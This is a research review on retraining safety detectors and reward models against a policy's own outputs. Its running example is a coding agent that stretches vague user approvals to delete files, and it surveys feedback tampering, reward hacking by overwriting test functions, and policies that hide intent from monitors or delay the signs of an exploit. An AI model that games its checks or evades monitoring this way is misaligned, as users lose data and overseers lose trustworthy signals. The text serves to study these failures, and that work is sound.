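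Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. For the consent detector, this is the mix of sessions and labels that follows its release. Retraining means choosing the parameters $q$ that fit this data best:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{q}\, \bar\ell\bigl(q, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

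Here $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters $q$ fits the data. A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it brings about is at least as low as any other model's loss would be on the data that model would bring about.

The stable and optimal models can differ even in a coin-tossing example. A feature $x$ is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable model predicts the true probabilities exactly and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. The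 optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, but this makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the error to 0.1833.

The gap can be much larger. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which the model affects both the mean and the spread of the data. If both respond with a strength of 0.5, retraining settles at twice the lowest achievable loss.

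Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. They also distinguish *learning*, which lowers the loss by fitting current conditions better, from *steering*, which lowers it by making the data easier to predict.

Even a performatively optimal safety detector can fail to prevent harm. Suppose the detector approves any deletion in a session that mentions cleaning up, the agent obtains such a remark before every deletion, and reviewers label all of these deletions as consented. Retraining returns the same detector with zero loss, so it is both performatively stable and performatively optimal. Users still lose files they never agreed to lose, because the loss measures only disagreement with the labels, and the agent's behaviour has led reviewers to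 record consent that users never gave.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable point when the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically when $\varepsilon L/\gamma < 1$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data move per unit change in the parameters, $L$ measures the smoothness of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures its curvature. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A consent detector could alternate similarly if incidents under a lax version led to harsh labels, and complaints under the strict version that followed led to lenient ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that reward models generally fail the convergence condition, because a small change to one can greatly change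 the policy that maximizes it.

A single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally intractable to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by drawing at random from a series of model versions. A uniform mixture of these versions approaches stability however the data change in response, provided the training method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch gives versions that stay close to one half. This removes the instability, but a stable mixture, like a single stable model, can still agree with bad labels.

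### What repeated retraining converges to

These results leave open what the stable point looks like when the old model strongly influences the new data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this for a simple case. Let $f_t(x)$ be the score that version $t$ gives to case $x$. Suppose the average new label for that case is

$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

The first term is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the deployed model, with strength $\alpha > 0$. The second is feedback from the model, with strength $\beta$. For a consent detector, $\beta$ would be large if reviewers saw the old score and relied on it.

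Developers fit the next version by least squares, with a penalty $\delta \ge 0$ on large scores. Write $m$ for the average label above. For each case, the new score $a$ minimizes $(a - m)^2 + \delta a^2$. Setting the derivative $2(a-m) + 2\delta a$ to zero gives $a = m/(1+\delta)$, and therefore

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This formula stays the same when deployment makes some cases more common and others rarer, as long as every kind of case still appears in the labelled data. That is a strong assumption when reviews come mainly from actions the detector blocked. The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to score each case separately.

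A fixed point must satisfy $(1+\delta)f = \alpha f^* + \beta f$, so

$$f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, f^*$$

Subtracting the fixed point from the update shows that each retraining multiplies the remaining distance by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. The scores therefore converge from any starting point exactly when $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$. Hardt's example is a click that depends 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, the fixed point is $\frac{0.1}{1-0.9} f^* = f^*$, so retraining recovers quality in full despite its small share in each label. A large enough $\delta$ makes retraining converge even when $\beta$ is above 1.

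Hardt stresses that a penalty preserves the direction of the signal but not its absolute size. That is fine for ranking videos, where only the order matters, but a detector compares its scores with a threshold. If the correct score for a deletion is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.8, a penalty of $\delta = 0.2$ halves the fixed point to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then let the deletion through, even though its labels are unbiased. Developers could correct for the shrinkage if they knew $\beta$.

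### A stable bias behaves like a stable signal

Hardt's result is that a small but stable signal in the labels outweighs a lot of feedback. This helps a detector when the signal is true, but the derivation only requires the signal to be stable, so a constant error in the labels can outweigh the feedback too.

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Hardt's. The consent detector gives the deletion of the raw measurements a score of 0.90, well above its blocking threshold of 0.5. Each new label averages a true signal of 0.18, plus 0.8 times the old detector's score, minus a constant bias of 0.1 towards the agent. With no penalty,

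$$f_{t+1} = 0.18 + 0.8 f_t - 0.1 = 0.08 + 0.8 f_t$$

Without the bias the score would stay at 0.90, because $0.18/(1-0.8) = 0.90$. With it, the fixed point is $0.08/0.2 = 0.40$, and the score after $t$ retrainings is $0.40 + 0.50 \times 0.8^t$:

| Retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.484 |

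The detector begins to allow the deletion at the eighth retraining. Feedback multiplies the bias of 0.1 per label by $1/(1-\beta) = 5$, so the resulting shift approaches 0.5. Retraining amplifies the true signal by the same factor, from 0.18 to 0.90, so it does not separate the signal from the bias.

The change that crosses the threshold is the smallest so far, at 0.021, compared with 0.100 in the first round. An acceptance gate that compares each version only with the previous one would therefore measure its smallest change yet in the round when the verdict flips. Starting with an excellent detector doesn't help much, because only 17% of the initial distance from the fixed point remains after eight rounds. The damage is reversible, though. If someone removed the bias after the eighth round, the next score would be 0.567 and the detector would block the deletion again, but the score would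 take seven rounds to get back above 0.8.

Hardt shows how to estimate $\beta$ from three successive versions. In the model, each change in the scores is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change. Write $d_1$ for the change in a case's score from the first version to the second, and $d_2$ for the change from the second to the third. Across many cases, the estimate is

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_1 d_2)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_1^2)}$$

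where both means run over a fixed reference distribution of cases. For the single deletion above, this is $(0.720-0.800)/(0.800-0.900) = 0.8$, which is correct. Developers can therefore forecast after two retrainings that the score is heading for 0.40, long before it crosses the threshold. But the same calculation gives the stable part of the labels as $0.800 - 0.8 \times 0.900 = 0.08$. It cannot reveal that this consists of a true 0.18 and a bias of −0.1. That requires labels from outside the loop.

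The estimate also fails when conditions change between rounds. If the bias grew from 0.10 to 0.12 at the second retraining, the scores would be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The formula would then give $\beta = 1$, implying that the detector has no stable point, although the true value is still 0.8. Hardt derives the extra terms that cause such errors and concludes that the estimate needs further assumptions about how the signal and the feedback change. Pressure on reviewers tends to vary, so a single estimate from three versions is not very reliable.

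Feedback can also differ between cases, and Hardt's equations then apply to each case separately. Suppose reviewers rely on the old score heavily for vague approvals ($\beta = 0.8$) but only slightly for clear ones ($\beta = 0.2$). The same bias of 0.1 eventually shifts scores by 0.5 for vague approvals and by only 0.125 for clear ones. Developers could compensate for an equal drop in every score by lowering the threshold, but unequal drops can change the order of the cases, which a lower threshold can't correct.

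Fresh labels weaken the feedback, but old labels can keep influencing the detector. Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real text and the previous model's output, and the same arithmetic applies to a detector trained partly on its predecessor's verdicts. If half of each new training set is fresh, the detector's distance from what it would learn from fresh data alone halves every round. If developers instead keep adding equal amounts of fresh and model-generated data to one growing pool, the distance shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many rounds. In both cases the detector converges to whatever the fresh labels contain, including any shared bias.

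### Planning and selection

None of these equations includes a motive, so a detector's drift in the policy's favour is not in itself evidence that the policy intended it. A policy that *plans* to influence its detector would choose its current actions for their effect on a later version of the detector. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term *feedback tampering* for cases where an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. It finds no principled reason why an advanced system could not discover such exploits, since people can easily see how the system would benefit from them.

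Selection can produce the same result without a plan. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their scores by changing their future data. In the paper, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick it up more often than by chance, even with ample training. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right answer is always zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, which reduces later errors. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by not exploiting this.

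The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now failed. The copying step favoured learners whose earlier predictions happened to have made later data easier, so no individual learner had to look ahead. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. These are toy environments built to contain the incentive, so they show that the mechanism works but not how common it is.

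Developers of the coding agent run an outer loop of this kind if they develop several versions of the agent, put each through a few rounds with its own retrained detector, and keep the version with the fewest detected violations. The winner may be the version that deletes most carefully, or the one whose sessions happened to produce the most lenient detector. Comparing all versions on one common detector removes the advantage of having a lenient detector, but a version can still benefit from exploiting the common detector's errors.

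Krueger and colleagues tested a countermeasure called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it caused earlier. For the coding agent, this would mean scoring each version with a detector retrained on another version's sessions. Swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. It would probably also do little for detectors if every version relied on the same vague approvals, since each would be scored by a detector that another version had loosened in the same way.

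The route a policy takes may depend on how developers train it. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training leads reinforcement learning to favour reasoning about reward over habits that score well without it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A coding agent that has only acquired the habit of stretching approvals should do so whether or not anyone will use the session for retraining. An agent that plans has a reason to treat the two kinds of session differently, so developers could look for a difference. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the agent isn't planning, because it may not be able to tell which sessions will be used for retraining, or may have guessed that someone is comparing them.

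## When does retraining on the policy's outputs correct the detector?

A detector can become unreliable even if every label it learned from was right, because the policy it monitors changes. Suppose an early consent detector relies mainly on whether the user has mentioned cleaning up. In the sessions it learned from, 100 deletions followed such a remark and the user had agreed to 90 of them, so allowing them all was a reasonable rule. Developers then optimize the agent, and it starts to rely on the remark when deleting other folders too. Of the next 100 deletions that follow such a remark, the user has agreed to only 30. Blocking them is now the better rule. The old data doesn't show this, but correct labels on current sessions would.

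Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument precise for reward models. Developers fit a reward model to responses from a starting policy $\pi_1$, then use it to score a policy $\pi_i$ that has changed during training. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons between responses from $\pi_i$. Unlimited data from $\pi_1$ would yield the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $L_1$, but the best parameters for the current policy, $\theta^*$, minimize $L_i$. Therefore

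$$L_i(\theta^\circ) \ge L_i(\theta^*)$$

and more data from the old policy does not close the gap. The gap arises because a reward model is usually too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so it matches them best where it has the most data. A consent detector that also considered which folder was at stake could be right about both the old and the new sessions, but every detector leaves something out.

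*ActProbe* (2026) applies the idea to robots, using a detector that spots failing runs early so that training can abandon them. The researchers retrain it from scratch at every policy update, on up to 400 recent episodes plus a fixed set of 200 from before reinforcement learning began. They keep the fixed set because an improving robot fails less often, and recent episodes alone would eventually contain too few failures to learn from. A consent detector for an improving agent would face the same shortage, but accurate labels are much easier to get for the robot because each completed episode clearly succeeds or fails.

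### Four rounds with a fixed labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is training against a reward model. Each of the study's four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
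2. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better response in each pair, in place of human raters.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), learns from these choices.
4. A policy trains for 6,000 steps on the small model's scores.

The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They looked for *overoptimization*, where the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. They also measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs and is expressed here in nats. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats ended with negative gold scores. Retraining corrected this large error. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model kept positive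 gold scores at the same distance, however the researchers had combined the data.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest round's comparisons worked less well, and a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better. Keeping everything probably helped mostly by providing more data, since by the fourth round the full set was four times as large. If old comparisons helped mainly by preserving evidence about old exploits, the mixed sample should have done better. The experiment also makes old data look more useful than it may be in practice, because the gold model's labels never change. A label from round one is still right in round four, whereas a team that has revised its definition of consent may need to relabel old cases before reusing them.

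Combining the reward models themselves, for example by averaging their scores, gave no clear gain over using the latest one. But with the 160-million-parameter models, combining them came close to the results of training on all the data.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration. Average scores do not show all of this overoptimization. In every round, the discrepancy between the full distributions of small-model and gold scores grew again once the policy had moved far enough from the data used for retraining.

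The fixed gold model rules out label drift because it labels a given response the same way however often the policy produces it and whichever reward model is in use. It also defines quality within the experiment, so its labels cannot be wrong. In the terms of Hardt's equations, the labels contain neither feedback nor bias. Lax labelling therefore cannot have caused the overoptimization that remained. The study shows what retraining does when labels stay accurate, but not whether they would stay accurate in practice.

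Correcting the reward model did not always correct the policy. Restarting from the initial policy in each round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, which left further training with less variation to work with. Blending the trained policy's weights with those of its starting point did better, but did not fix the worst runs. If a team retrains the consent detector but keeps training an agent that already treats approvals as broader than they are, the agent could continue to do so, and the team could wrongly conclude that the detector is still at fault.

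### Reweighting old labels

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse old ones. They give each labelled pair a weight that reflects how much likelier the current policy is to produce it. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The full ratio also contains the probability that raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, in both the numerator and the denominator. The method assumes that raters would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy produced it, so this probability cancels. The method therefore corrects the mix of cases but does not correct any wrong labels.

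Reweighting the old data to match the current agent's behaviour can even make wrong labels more influential. Suppose the old data contain 90 deletions that the user approved by name and 10 that rest on vague approvals, while the current agent produces both kinds equally often. Each deletion is weighted by its kind's new share divided by its old share, so a named approval gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a vague one gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. If reviewers mislabelled four of the ten vague approvals, those mistakes rise from 4% of the total weight to 20%.

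The method did well in tests where a gold model supplied the labels. On a summarization task with a policy of about one billion parameters, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after two reweighted retrainings, compared with 62.9% under ordinary training. But the method also changes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Each time it refits the reward model, it resets the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead. In a comparison with a single random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted retraining raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%.

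The researchers also kept the weights stable by raising each to the power 0.001, which flattens them heavily. A pair that has become a thousand times more likely then gets less than 1% more weight, although ratios for long responses can be far larger than a thousand. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the moved reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with overlapping authorship, offers the explanation that resetting the reference leads the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model is more accurate. On this account, a policy can improve by moving to where its detector is accurate, without any correction to the detector.

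The 2025 experiments also included an older method that does the opposite, sampling fresh outputs from the current policy but generating the labels automatically. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the method had fewer training samples in the summarization tests and its results varied a lot between seeds. Still, it is what we would expect if fresh outputs need accurate labels to be of much use.

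### Repairs that stay close to the reported exploit

Developers who find an exploit will naturally want to add examples of it to the training data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. As training went on, the reward kept rising while scores on an outside counselling benchmark fell, and about 60% of replies came to start with "Okay". A second language model read samples of the replies during training and identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage.

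The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of the habits and the preferred reply showed none. They added these to about 30,000 original pairs and refitted the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were different this time.

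This might mean that every repaired reward model has further exploits, but the labels also had a weakness, because each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If that model gave high scores to a bad habit that was not on the list, the new training data could present the habit as good. A team would make the same mistake if it took its examples of proper consent from the sessions that the old detector rated safest. Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties updated during training as new habits appeared. With the original reward model, this raised the benchmark score near the end of training from 3.39 to 3.84.

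*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that training on known failures teaches models mainly about similar failures. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to refuse particular *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around safety training. The models' refusal rate on other jailbreaks depended strongly on how close those were to the training prompts. The paper's theory treats each training example as protecting everything within a radius $\varepsilon$. In a toy version, an evaluator has five attacks spaced evenly around a circle of circumference 1, and the developer can train on each attack it sees and on copies shifted by a third of the circle. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15, all five attacks succeed once. If $\varepsilon$ is just above 1/15, the developer can stop the sequence after three. In both cases, an auditor who only retries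 reported attacks would see a complete repair.

*Safety hardening* repeats this process, with an attacker looking for prompts that work and developers training the model to resist them. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a 2026 study, found that attack success fell to safe levels within three rounds. But when models were hardened against only one of three published attack methods (PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN), the other kinds still succeeded at double-digit rates.

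Training against several kinds of attack at once still left the problem of choosing how many harmless prompts to include. The study scored direct safety, refusals of harmless requests, and robustness across attack families, and no proportion of harmless prompts it tested gave acceptable results on all three. Of the three audits that check only two of these scores, two approved models that were not robust. The study hardened the language model itself rather than a separate detector, but a consent detector needs similar checks: misses on the exploits used in retraining, wrongful blocks, and misses on exploits kept out of retraining. The study also proposes that a model's documentation list the attack families it was hardened against, which would be just as useful for a detector.

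Looking for exploits before the policy finds them can help. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) added adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, and the policy then kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with standard RLHF. The best quality it reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying the decline in quality.

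### When the detector is not the main problem

A policy sometimes keeps using an exploit because the penalty is too small, not because its detector needs retraining. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on tasks with known loopholes and penalized it whenever a monitor flagged an exploit. The monitors stayed fixed throughout training. In the main task, the model could pass a programming problem by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

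Passing earned 3.0 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so an undetected exploit was worth 3.5. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. With a penalty of 3.0 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.80 \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

Halving the penalty changes these figures to 2.15 and 1.40, so the exploit earns more reward even though the monitor is just as accurate. Retraining the monitor cannot fix a penalty that is too small. In the experiments, small or rare penalties did not reduce the exploit at all. The model learned it despite occasional penalties, without first learning to evade the monitor.

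Stronger penalties suppressed the exploit more often but also encouraged evasion. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. Simulated monitors with random errors, including one that was right only 70% of the time, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of exploit, which gives the policy a pattern to learn that random errors don't.

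One of the experiments comes close to retraining on the policy's own outputs. Wong and colleagues fitted a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to outputs from three earlier runs in which the exploit had emerged. When they repeated those runs with the probe as monitor, the exploit never took hold, and the model's activations did not shift to lower the probe's score. In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed the exploit, but the activations shifted about as much as they did with a probe trained on unrelated data. Using the policy's own outputs had produced a much better detector, but training against it had already begun to make it less reliable.

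Using a different model judge may not solve the problem. In three runs where the policy learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. If such a judge also labels the new cases for retraining, those labels will be unreliable.

A frozen detector is enough in some settings. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that a monitor built from an earlier version of the model kept exploits rare throughout training on a coding task, while the share of successful honest answers rose.

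Confirming that a detector works requires evidence from outside it. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models against monitors that cut off the model's written reasoning early and tested whether it had already settled on its final answer, a sign that it had copied the visible test's answer into its code. The median suspicion score ended at zero in all six runs with these monitors, and only the hidden tests showed that the runs differed. The share of outputs that passed the visible test but failed hidden ones was between 9% and 16% in three runs, and between 88% and 94% in the other three. Some models had learned to begin with generic planning, which delayed the sign without removing the exploit.

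### What retraining needs in order to correct

Retraining the consent detector on the agent's sessions should bring it closer to the intended concept under these conditions:

- **Independent verdicts.** The labels are independent of the agent and the old detector, for example because someone asks users what they agreed to without showing them the detector's decision.
- **Current cases, including violations.** The sample covers what the agent does now, includes deletions that the old detector allowed, and still contains enough unconsented ones.
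- **Visible evidence.** The detector can see the facts that settle each case, including any limits the user had in mind.
- **An outside test after further training.** Developers optimize the agent against the new detector, then measure unconsented deletions without using that detector, and include kinds of exploit that they left out of retraining.

For retraining to correct the detector, it matters most that the labels are independent of the policy. If they are biased in the policy's favour, training on a sample that closely matches its current behaviour makes the detector lenient exactly where the policy can exploit it.

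In their survey, Wang and colleagues say that repeatedly updating both the evaluator and the policy, which they call *co-evolution*, keeps supervision up to date. But they warn that without outside grounding the two may converge on "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". This is a particular concern when a language model labels the fresh outputs, or when the policy judges its own. They cite URPO, which trains one model as both policy and evaluator. Its self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary. They also cite an experiment by Baker and others in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intent while continuing to exploit the task.

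The evidence for the warning is incomplete. Baker's experiment shows a policy adapting to a monitor, and URPO shows an evaluator failing without outside data. The joint equilibrium is still mostly a prediction, although the theory of performative stability shows how it could arise. The survey's main remedies are human preference data and adversarial training of the evaluator. Human data can ground the evaluator only if the labellers recognise exploits.

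## Why do reviewers and model judges label exploits as acceptable?

Even if the people who label the coding agent's deletions receive a fair sample of cases and no pressure to clear flags, they may still label the loss of the measurements as consented to. What they count as consent can shift with the sessions they read, and a well-presented session can make a bad deletion look reasonable. Presentation can mislead model judges too, and training a policy against a judge makes the problem worse.

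### Standards that follow the outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. In the prepared task, the model extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen picked the checks that best matched their grades. Each session lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

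The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

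Some of this is probably learning. Shankar and colleagues compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, and one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Someone who adds a criterion for an unforeseen failure has learned something about the task. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to defend, because those two participants had learned how often the model failed, which is not a reason to want fewer proper nouns. The study cannot show how common each kind of change was, since it had no comparison group grading a different model's outputs. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but single sessions with nine people can't establish that.

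In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the stages more cleanly. They had domain experts, lay users and five language models write criteria for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and again after reading an output. The criteria changed after the reading, and all three groups wrote criteria about features of the output. Experts also reacted to the output's errors and lay users to its gaps, but the language models did neither. This makes the learning interpretation more plausible for people than for models. If a team showed a model the agent's sessions and then asked it to write the labelling rule for consent, the rule might well require "an earlier message about cleaning up" simply because every session contained one.

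### When violations become rarer or more common

A reviewer's standard can also change while the written rule stays the same. In the first of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students each saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each one was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had not changed.

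Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect, and neither did asking them to stay consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent. The study closest to label review had 84 students approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. As the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

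When an agent improves and its serious violations disappear, this effect makes reviewers stricter, because they start to flag milder ones. But a spreading exploit makes violations more common. One of the seven studies tested an increase by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. A reviewer who reads more and more stretched approvals may likewise find each one less remarkable.

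One influential explanation, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss, is *range-frequency theory*. It holds that people judge a case partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent cases. In a simple version, the judged seriousness of a case with actual seriousness $x$ is

$$J = w\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-w)\,F(x)$$

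where $F(x)$ is the share of recent cases that are less serious and $w$ is the weight on the range. Take invented numbers: $w$ is 0.5, recent deletions run from 0 to 10 in seriousness, deleting the measurements is a 6, and a reviewer flags anything with $J$ of at least 0.5. If 70% of recent cases are less serious, $J = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65$ and the reviewer flags the deletion. Once the exploit has spread and only 30% are less serious, $J$ is 0.45 and the same deletion passes.

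Feedback can reverse these effects. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an earlier version of the dot task in which people were told after each answer whether it was right, and they called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rarer. In the paper's own experiments, novices and medical professionals looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report one if they received feedback, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, there was little or no shift.

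*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were much more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, and feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no". Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated. The likely cause of this shift is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "no" was right, so people come to expect it.

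For someone labelling violations, the combined results look like this:

| | Violations become rarer | Violations become more common |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Stricter with dots, faces and research proposals; little or no change with blood cells | More lenient with dots |
| Feedback after each verdict | More lenient | Stricter |

Reviewers who judge consent seldom find out whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, notes that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. A labelling tool may instead show reviewers whether they agreed with the current detector. If that detector allows most deletions, this feedback will mostly reward approval, and reviewers could learn to be lenient without anyone asking them to. The effect could also outlast the tool, since *How one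 block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that a block of rare targets with feedback left people more reluctant to report targets in the next block.

Refitting the detector can add its own bias. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a test set where that category made up 161 of 999 items, the network identified 61% of the rare items and nearly all of the common ones. Models that minimize overall error tend to favour the common category, so a detector fitted mostly to consented deletions may classify too many deletions as consented, even if reviewers label every case correctly.

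### Wrong answers that read well

A frozen model judge's standard doesn't shift, but the judge makes errors, and training can lead a policy to them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The only reward was a frozen judge's assessment of whether the final answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. Wang used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy–judge pairs and 42 runs.

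Judges accepted more answers as training went on, in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded acceptance. Accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pair's average. For the smaller policy, 150 training steps changed the results as follows:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
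| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with the answer key, so the judge may not have caused the flat result in the last row. The judges probably did cause the steep falls in the upper rows, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when it was trained with the answer key.

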